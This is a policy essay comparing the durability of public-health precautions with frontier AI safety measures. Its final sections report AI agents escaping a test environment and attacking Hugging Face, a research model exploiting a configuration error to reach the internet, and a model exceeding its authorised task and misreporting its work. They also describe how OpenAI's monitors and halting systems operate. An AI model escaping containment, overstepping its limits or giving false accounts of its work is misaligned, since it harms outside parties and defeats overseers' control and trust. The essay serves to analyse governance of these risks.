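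| Case | Proven benefit | Low burden | Passive | Fixed equipment | Outside enforcer | Private gain | Habit | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewers (lasted) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chlorinated water (lasted) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fluoridated water (ending in places) | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
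| Pasteurization by dairies (lasted) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Limits on raw-milk sales (loosening) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Hospital hand cleaning (falls when unwatched) | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignition interlock (gone in little over a year) | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Seat belts (lasted) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
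| Helmet laws (repealed or weakened in most states) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| English smallpox vaccination law (weakened, then ended) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| School measles vaccination (held for two decades, now slipping) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Malaria spraying (often lapsed) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
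| Pandemic masks and closures (mostly retired) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Many of these cells are judgement calls, and adding them up would mislead because the cases are not independent. Belts, helmets and the interlock, for instance, all come from American road safety. But it is still informative to see where explanations fail to fit the cases. Proven benefit gets only one clear "yes" and habit gets none, while outside enforcement gets only one "no".

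### Where each explanation fails

Proven benefit explains helmet laws least well. In 1978 Congress ordered a study of the first wave of repeals, so legislators in the second wave could see what had happened, but they repealed their laws anyway. Proven benefit also fails to explain sewers and pasteurization, which spread long before anyone had a good estimate of the lives they saved.

Hospital hand cleaning shows that a low burden is not enough to make a precaution last. The Warsaw ward had alcohol rub at every bed, yet use still fell back. The burden explanation is better at predicting which precautions fail. The interlock and the pandemic closures each burdened millions of people at once, and neither lasted long.

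Two states have banned fluoridation even though it is passive, and most people wear seat belts even though belts are an active precaution. A passive design keeps people from forgetting a precaution, but a legislature can still repeal it.

The seat-belt interlock is evidence against both the fixed-equipment and outside-enforcement explanations. It was built into cars and a federal agency required it, but neither fact protected it for long. Fixed equipment protects a precaution when removing it is more trouble than leaving it in place. That is true of a sewer, but disabling an interlock made the car easier to use. A federal agency can enforce a rule only while Congress allows it.

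Even so, outside enforcement has some of the best evidence of the eight explanations. The strongest comes from 1995, when Congress stopped penalizing states without motorcycle helmet laws but kept the penalty for those without seat belt laws. Several states then weakened their helmet laws, while belt laws stayed in place.

Chlorination is the awkward case for private gain, because it has lasted although a waterworks earns nothing extra from it.

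Habit is weakest as an explanation for the hospital units that stopped tracking staff with badges, because their improvement in hand cleaning disappeared. It has some support from Colorado, where most riders kept wearing helmets after the state repealed its helmet law.

Raw milk fits the visible-harm explanation worst, because states kept loosening their rules despite traceable outbreaks. Visible harm apparently protects a precaution only if people blame the harm on the precaution's absence and have more influence than those who want to remove it.

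### Combinations that survive

Private gain sustains a precaution better when there are few points of control. Pasteurization had both. Flint's corrosion control depended on one treatment plant but earned the city nothing. Relying on one plant made the treatment easy to check, but it also meant the whole city could lose it at once.

Seat belts suggest another combination, in which outside enforcement continues until a habit forms. Police campaigns and a federal funding condition have supported belt use for decades. The gap in belt use between states with strong and weak enforcement laws has narrowed, as we would expect if habit were replacing enforcement. By contrast, federal pressure for helmet laws lasted only nine years the first time. Habit may never be enough for hospital staff, in which case hospitals would have to keep checking.

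Chlorination has a third combination, quick harm if it stops and a federal duty that local officials cannot waive. Fluoridation has neither.

These combinations come from the same cases they explain, so they are hypotheses to test on other cases. They also leave out organised opponents. Motorcyclists, raw-milk producers and parents fined in Victorian England each helped to weaken a precaution.

### How policies create supporters and opponents

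Political scientists study such groups as part of policy feedback. Paul Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies affect later politics mainly by giving people resources and incentives, and by providing information and cues that shape how people interpret politics.

Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War show how a policy can create its own supporters. As the pensions expanded, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. Dairies that pasteurize are a rough equivalent, since they have a commercial reason to oppose raw milk. But most precautions create fewer such supporters because, unlike a veteran who receives a pension, someone whom clean water saved from typhoid doesn't know they benefited. Rose's prevention paradox therefore makes it harder to build political support for a precaution,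 as well as to persuade individuals to follow it.

The second kind of feedback may have helped seat belts. A law can signal that wearing one is normal, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of fines.

Pierson described the research at the time as mostly anecdotal, and later work has made feedback look less dependable. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler examined American opinion of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law. They argue that feedback does not always occur and varies considerably in form. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, which discusses the same law and the Dodd-Frank Act's tightening of financial regulation, argues that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile existing policies are. So passing a health law does not guarantee that its beneficiaries will organise to defend it.

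A policy can also undermine itself. Political scientists have proposed three ways in which this happens in democracies:

- An organised group suffers losses that nobody expected.
- Politicians appeal to voters who are especially averse to losses.
- New alternatives to the policy become available.

England's vaccination law of 1867, the only case that involved erosion, fits the first explanation fairly well, because repeated fines gave some parents a strong reason to organise against it. COVID-19 vaccines fit the third, because they gave governments an alternative to closing schools and businesses.

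In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studies what happened to major American reforms after they passed, covering taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes these as reforms on behalf of the general public, without the support of powerful interest groups and often against their wishes. Many public-health precautions start from the same weak position.

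Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the policy subsystem, the settled circle of officials, legislators and interest groups that ran the area. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, so airlines could no longer ask the board for protection. Chicago's milk rules had a milder effect: once dealers had to heat all the milk, farmers probably had less reason to fight the city over testing their cows. Helmet laws left motorcyclists free to lobby their legislators and gave them a reason to do it.

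How a programme is funded also seems to affect whether it survives. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Stuart Kasdin said he had found that programmes can survive better if they work through the tax code or as entitlements, which pay everyone who qualifies. Health and social welfare programmes had more difficulty surviving. Sewage testing has neither advantage, because Congress has to keep voting money for it.

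### Do emergency measures fade or stick?

Anthony Downs and Robert Higgs seem to make opposite predictions about precautions that begin in a crisis. In 1972 Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists, but few people outside the affected group notice it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes eager to solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
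4. Public interest gradually declines.
5. The problem remains in limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

Simonpoli (2023) summarises three features of the problems that usually go through this cycle. A minority suffers from them far more than most people do, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting enough to hold attention as news. Tuberculosis in New York in the 1970s had the first feature and probably the third. But Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort afterwards than before.

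The economic historian Higgs thinks crises leave government permanently larger through a "ratchet", which he describes in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009). Government expands during an emergency, then shrinks, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. Frightened people demand that officials do something, which lets officials and interest groups push through plans they have wanted for years.

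The two predictions mostly concern different things. Downs was writing about public attention. Higgs accepts that the public tires of new burdens, especially once the reason for them seems gone. In his account, some agencies, laws and court decisions remain, and the people who benefit from them defend them. An agency may also find a new purpose. The War Finance Corporation, which directed money to American industry during the First World War, financed exports afterward.

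Together, these theories predict that burdens on the general public will fade, while agencies and laws with organised beneficiaries will stay. COVID-19 closures and San Francisco's mask requirement fit the first prediction. The General Board of Health fits the second poorly, since it was an agency with its own law and Parliament still abolished it after ten years.

The pandemic also produced something close to the reverse of Higgs's ratchet, as many states cut back their officials' emergency public-health powers. A Hoover Institution article used his theory to argue for pessimism about how far government would retreat after COVID-19. Higgs's own argument offers a reason for the reversal, because he thinks the ratchet requires a public that sees government as its rescuer in an emergency, and many Americans came to distrust health officials. Emergency health powers also have fewer organised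 beneficiaries than a military budget or a farm subsidy.

Higgs, a long-standing critic of big government, draws mainly on wars and economic crises. His ratchet diagram illustrates the general idea and does not plot measurements. Downs based his cycle on his impressions of environmental politics.

Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea more systematically by coding 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, including new bodies, replacements and abolitions. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity. In seven of the twelve areas with opinion polls to compare, public concern peaked in the same decade, and in four it peaked in the decade before.

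They also found that activity in five policy areas was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's view that attention does not fall all the way back. But their decades differ in length, because the "1930s" begin in 1933 and the "1970s" run to mid-1982. Dividing their counts by the number of years shows that transport had less activity after its peak than before it, about 1.8 changes a year compared with 2.2. Housing also peaked in the middle of the period, and its activity was lower afterwards than before, at about 1.5 changes a year compared with 2.3, but they left it out of the five. They included education, even though its total activity peaked in the final decade and there was no later period to compare. Activity did rise in defence, international affairs and welfare, so the evidence supports Downs, but less strongly than the average suggests.

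Peters and Hogwood also point out that if the public learns the cost of solving a problem only after the government has set up an agency, the agency will not automatically disappear when interest declines. London committed itself to decades of sewer repayments while the Great Stink was fresh in people's minds, whereas American sewage testing started with only emergency money.

### What happens when a law has an expiry date

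Legislators often add sunset clauses to emergency laws to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) concludes that such laws usually continue past their original expiry date. It cites an international study by John Finn, which found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. In the United States, 16 sections of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the Act several times after very limited evaluation.

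Nobody seems to have a reliable renewal rate for temporary laws in general. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) noted that there were still few empirical studies. Anti-terrorism laws may also be unusual, because police and security agencies want to keep the powers and the heaviest burdens fall on a few suspects. Pandemic restrictions burdened almost everyone, which may be why governments let so many of them lapse.

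The reviews that accompany renewal are often brief. Molloy and colleagues give several British examples:

- In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords spoke in a debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister who had proposed it.
- In 2006 only 13 members of Parliament attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts.
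- A committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to renew a later terrorism law for five years.
- Members of Parliament had 90 minutes for the first six-month review of the Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers sweeping powers and had itself passed in about four days.

More time would not necessarily give legislators better information. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses generally fail to deliver the extra information and flexibility their supporters promise. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that the government's regular reports on the Coronavirus Act had little detail and did not cover the Act's effects on equality or human rights.

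American states use sunset reviews for ordinary agencies too. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) explains that reviewers can recommend ending a law or board, changing it or leaving it alone. These reviews are also a burden and can erode. A 1990 survey that Molloy and colleagues cite found that 12 states had dropped theirs, for reasons that included cost, lobbying and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

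Some sunset clauses do work. Since 2003 Australia has set most government regulations to expire after ten years unless officials exempt them or delay the date, and an official review judged the system effective overall. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that such laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal requires an active decision. Gersen warns that temporary laws have a political "dark side" but thinks they should be the norm in certain well-defined areas.

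A high renewal rate does not prove that sunset clauses have failed, because renewal is sometimes the right decision, as it was for Britain's seat-belt law. Finn argues that the clauses should be judged by whether they improve information and debate. But many reviews are poor, so renewal is weak evidence that a measure works, and expiry is weak evidence that people no longer need it.

### A better test

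Thirteen cases are too few to separate eight explanations. If each explanatory factor could only be present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations, and thirteen cases could cover at most thirteen of them. The factors also tend to occur together, as they do in the case of sewers.

Nearly all the cases are American or British, and most are famous as triumphs, scandals or political fights, so they may not be representative. The explanations also rely on hindsight. It is easier to find a weakness in fluoridation after two states have banned it than to predict which precautions will lose support.

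Close comparisons therefore deserve more weight than the table as a whole. The best two compare seat-belt laws with helmet laws after Congress changed the penalties in 1995, and chlorine with fluoride in the same water supply, though even these pairs differ in more than one way.

A better test would start with every health mandate from one place and period, such as the health ordinances that the fifty largest American cities passed between 1900 and 1920. Researchers would rate each ordinance on burden, enforcement, private gain and the other factors, using only documents from the time and without knowing what happened later. They would then follow each one to the present and record when it ended, whether people had already stopped obeying it and whether the danger had gone.

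Survival analysis, a method common in medical research, could then estimate how each factor changed an ordinance's yearly chance of ending, and it can include ordinances still in force. Researchers would have to count erosion and retirement separately, because repealing a rule against a vanished disease does not show that the rule was fragile. By a common rule of thumb, testing eight explanations would require at least eighty cases of erosion, about ten for each, and testing combinations would require more.

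Peters and Hogwood built their list of changes from a single government manual, so a project of this size is feasible if the records are good. Compliance would be the hardest part to reconstruct, because a city may have kept every ordinance it passed since 1900 without recording how many people obeyed them.

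## How far do AI safety measures resemble these precautions?

Since 2023, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have adopted several burdensome precautions, and some governments now require a few of them. None can yet be said to have lasted as sewers and seat belts have, because the oldest company policies are only about three years old and the alarm that prompted them is still growing. But competition is already putting pressure on these precautions, and one developer has withdrawn its most demanding promise.

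### The measures and who pays for them

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether it does what people tell it to. They also guard its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors a model while it runs. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert and are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that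 it is a false alarm.

Through incident reporting, the authorities or the public learn when safeguards have failed. Outside auditors check whether a developer is doing what it promised. The most drastic measure is to delay a model or stop training it.

| Measure | Who bears the burden | What is known of the cost | How often it must be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer, and customers who wait longer | Slower releases, with no public total | For every model |
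| Securing weights | The developer | No public total | Built once, then strengthened as models improve |
| Monitoring | The developer, and users who lose some privacy | About 20 percent extra computing at OpenAI | Constantly |
| Reporting incidents | The developer | Some staff time, plus the risk of lawsuits and lost trust | After every incident |
| Outside audits | The developer, which must also reveal secrets | No public total | Every year under an Illinois law, from 2028 |
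| Delaying or stopping a model | The developer, its investors and its customers | Weeks of lost training at OpenAI, with no public figure in dollars | A new decision for every model |

The 20 percent applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, and the company says the cost varies widely between tasks. The share of its whole budget is presumably smaller. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from making its research environment more secure, but gave no amount.

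All six measures protect the public passively, but many of them depend on people inside the company acting each time, as hand hygiene does in a hospital. Someone has to rerun the tests for each new model and decide whether a worrying result is bad enough to delay the release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was an early safety framework, a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

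Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense if "competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

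Anthropic (2026) did not mention the pause when it announced the new policy, but it did explain what had gone wrong with the old approach. The company had hoped that dangerous capabilities would be easy to recognise and would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had meanwhile turned towards economic growth and competitiveness.

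Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The company kept some precautions and added others. Since May 2025 it has used filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost has been reasonable. It now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, although its models did not require that review when it made the promise. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them.

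Dropping the promise to pause was erosion, since the danger remained and nothing equally strict replaced it. Anthropic can reasonably argue that pausing alone might have achieved little while less careful companies moved ahead. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing is burdensome, and Anthropic withdrew it, by its own account, before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to become very hard to meet. A company that writes its own rule can remove it as soon as it sees the burden coming, whereas American drivers lived with the ignition interlock for a year before Congress got rid of it.

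### OpenAI stops and starts

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

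OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This form of training rewards a model for success. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never paused development over safety until then.

Another reason, besides the attack, was the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It required extra safeguards during the development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company planned to release it. On 7 August OpenAI decided that a model called Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. By 1 September it was convinced that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws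 and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger safeguards.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During that pause, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

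OpenAI has also tightened its routine precautions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now trains research models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. If the halting system becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops. This works like the seat-belt interlock, except that OpenAI installed it voluntarily and its engineers could remove it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, though it called the most rigorous form of this an aspiration.

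OpenAI's voluntary pauses are evidence that competition does not always prevent a company from pausing. However, they followed escapes or alarming test results, much as San Francisco's first mask order won quick acceptance during an emergency. Of the two pauses with known lengths, one lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days.

As in hospitals, practice at AI companies can fall short of the rules. Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which models used tools. California sued the company in November, alleging that it had broken its own safety policies and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also alleges that the company had disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging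 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, 2026).

### State, European and federal law

American states have started turning these company policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of a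 year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework without anyone noticing.

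These laws give developers considerable choice about what to promise. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and it did not prevent the change. Such laws are therefore better at stopping developers from weakening precautions secretly than from doing so openly.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Lawmakers have since delayed and cut back other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

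Congress has not passed a comparable law, but it may override the states. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a national framework that would block state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also have overridden state laws, but would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it could lead to a federal standard.

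A higher level of government can end a precaution as well as enforce it. Illinois once stopped Chicago from requiring tests on dairy cows, and Utah stopped its towns from fluoridating their water. Whether a federal override would weaken AI precautions depends on what replaces the state laws. The power to block a model in the Senate proposal would be stronger than anything in SB 53, but a three-year ban on state rules that put little in their place would weaken precautions.

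California's suit shows that a state can also act without a special AI law. The suit relies on the state's general rules against unfair competition and public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal remedy for hazards such as filth and foul water.

### Likenesses

AI safety measures, like pasteurization, protect other people. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and California argues in its complaint that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from such tests. The Millian objection to helmet laws is therefore weak against most rules for AI developers. It is slightly stronger against safeguards that stop adults from using a model in ways that endanger only themselves.

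The benefit of AI safety measures is also hard to see. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will know what it would have done, and customers noticed only that a better product did not arrive in October. When a safeguard fails, by contrast, the failure can become worldwide news.

Careful companies can lose business to careless ones. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Certified milk had the same weakness because of its high price. Pasteurization saved dealers money, but only some AI safety measures benefit the companies that adopt them in a similar way. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A filter that blocks questions about biological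 weapons has much less commercial value, since very few paying customers would suffer from its absence. Under the private-gain explanation, tests of whether a model is reliable and honest should therefore last longer than precautions against rare catastrophes.

AI also has relatively few points of control. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they do it in large data centres. An inspector could visit all of these centres far more easily than the farms that once supplied New York's milk. This advantage disappears if a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and nobody can monitor every copy.

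### Differences

Pasteurization kept working on milk year after year. AI developers have no precaution that lasts in the same way, because a new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy, language models did little more than chat. Within two and a half years they could browse the web, run code and use computers. Such policies become outdated quickly. Anthropic's list of policy versions shows that the company had issued eight versions by May 2026, 32 months after the first.

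Frequent revision makes sense when the danger keeps changing, but it gives a company repeated chances to weaken a rule, and outsiders may struggle to tell a weakened rule from an updated one. A rule that nobody can change is risky too, as Congress's eight-second limit on seat-belt buzzers showed. Security systems and monitoring equipment should stay useful longer than lists of specific tests, since a developer can use them for successive models, but they also need strengthening as models get better at defeating them.

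A more serious difference is how much time there is to learn from mistakes. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) examines an earlier case in which scientists warned of a danger before most of the harm had happened. In 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that people would take too little of it and breed resistant microbes. Doctors had already seen resistant infections in trials in 1942. Within a few years of the war, most hospital infections with one common bacterium were resistant, and by the late 1960s over 80 percent of infections with it were resistant, both inside and outside hospitals.

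Governments responded slowly to antibiotic resistance and sometimes made it worse. Britain was considering controls on penicillin sales by 1947, but in 1953 Parliament allowed farmers to put antibiotics in animal feed even though members knew of the risk. An official report did not call for a partial ban until 1969. Stewart thinks governments still had good enough feedback to avoid the worst outcome for several decades, because resistance spread gradually and scientists could measure it.

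AI developers may not have 16 years to correct a mistake. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a study that takes a year could be several models out of date by the time it is published. Stewart left open how fast AI would develop, and therefore how the feedback would compare.

The escapes of 2026 show that AI can give small warnings before a catastrophe, and OpenAI acted on them. This weakens the claim that society will have no chance to learn. But the worst harms may not come with such warnings. An escaped agent that attacks a website reveals little about whether another model could help someone start an epidemic. A run of harmless incidents would also be weak evidence that a model is safe if it is capable enough to hide its mistakes. Bad milk, by comparison, caused outbreaks of much the same few diseases year after year, and investigators learned something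 from each outbreak that helped them understand the next.

Foreign competition is another difference. New York could make dealers heat their milk without worrying that London would overtake it. Governments worry that strict AI rules will help rivals abroad, especially in China, whose developers also publish the weights of some of their strongest models. Congress could threaten to withhold money from states without helmet laws, but no authority has comparable power over both the United States and China. Europe can make foreign companies meet its rules if they want to sell there, but that does not help with a dangerous model that a company trains elsewhere and never offers to Europeans.

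Finally, no AI safety measure is yet both as cheap and as effective as pasteurization, which cost roughly 1 percent of milk's selling price. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers. It is also only one layer of protection, and in September it caught a model that had got through another layer, the barrier between the research environment and the internet. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. When the monitor is an AI system, someone also has to check that the monitor works.

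AI safety measures are therefore more like the precautions dairies took before pasteurization. Like certified dairies, AI developers are using several expensive and incomplete precautions because nobody has found a single step that makes AI systems safe.

### What the public worries about

Most people say they want AI regulated. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In British polling, 89 percent wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

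A figure attributed to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, appears to show that the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. A change in the wording or in the people surveyed could account for much of the fall. The fall also fits poorly with another of the foundation's findings, that 70 percent want humans to stay in control of decisions. The Gallup and British polls were about regulation, so they do not directly contradict a fall in this particular fear, but they do not suggest that people have stopped wanting precautions.

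Better evidence suggests that some fears about AI lead people to act much more than others. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab published an experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act.

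Behaviour outside the experiment is consistent with its result. About 300 people joined a London march against AI extinction risk in February 2026, the largest protest its organisers had held. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, but the petitioners were also objecting to something they could see and might have to live beside.

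The AI safety measures that frontier developers find most burdensome, such as securing model weights and pausing training, guard mainly against rare or unfamiliar harms. They do not reduce everyday nuisances such as data-centre noise. Most voters may tell pollsters they approve of such precautions but not notice when a company drops one.

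## What would keep AI safety measures in place for decades, and should they be kept?

If most voters don't notice when a company drops a safety measure, something other than public alarm has to keep such measures in place. People who take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about how long restrictions should last. Their answers range from a year or two to forever.

### How long should restrictions last?

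In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that AI safety work will never end. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its owners want. The danger of nuclear war still remains because it depends on institutions. Casper expects that once powerful AI spreads, some of the people controlling it will be reckless or malicious, even if the systems reliably follow instructions. He therefore wants governments to build lasting expertise, demand more openness and prepare for disasters.

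A commenter replied that the challenge would last "a few decades at most", because AI far more capable than people would transform the institutions that now struggle to cope. Casper himself argued in another post that the acute period of danger must end at some point. Safety measures can still be needed after that, just as a city that ends its cholera epidemics by building sewers still has to maintain them.

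Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to ban frontier AI development, but not permanently. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone would get around the ban. They would use the time before then to make future researchers far more intelligent through biotechnology. Those researchers might then build superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person, without a fatal mistake on the first attempt.

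Yudkowsky and Soares write of holding out for "multiple decades", so even their temporary ban would have to last more than twice as long as the first federal pressure for American helmet laws, which lasted nine years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence but only temporarily pause advanced AI, according to *AI moratorium*, an index of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

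Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks for much less. He wants developers to slow down without stopping. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

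In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed laws that would limit how far AI can improve itself and require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators (outsiders with the same access as employees). A slowdown of a year or two would be temporary by design, but testing and audits have no obvious end date.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry more about what governments would do with lasting powers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call an intervention extraordinary if it does one or more of three things:

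- It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm.
- It burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

They argue that governments built the system for controlling nuclear weapons once, but new digital technologies will keep appearing. If each one justifies more control, government power over what people may build and publish will permanently expand.

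Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks. For example, hospitals and power grids could find and fix their software flaws, and companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would help whatever the source of the attack. But they depend on steady public spending on unseen dangers, and governments cut that kind of spending when they let malaria control and tuberculosis clinics run down. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have so far invested little in resilience.

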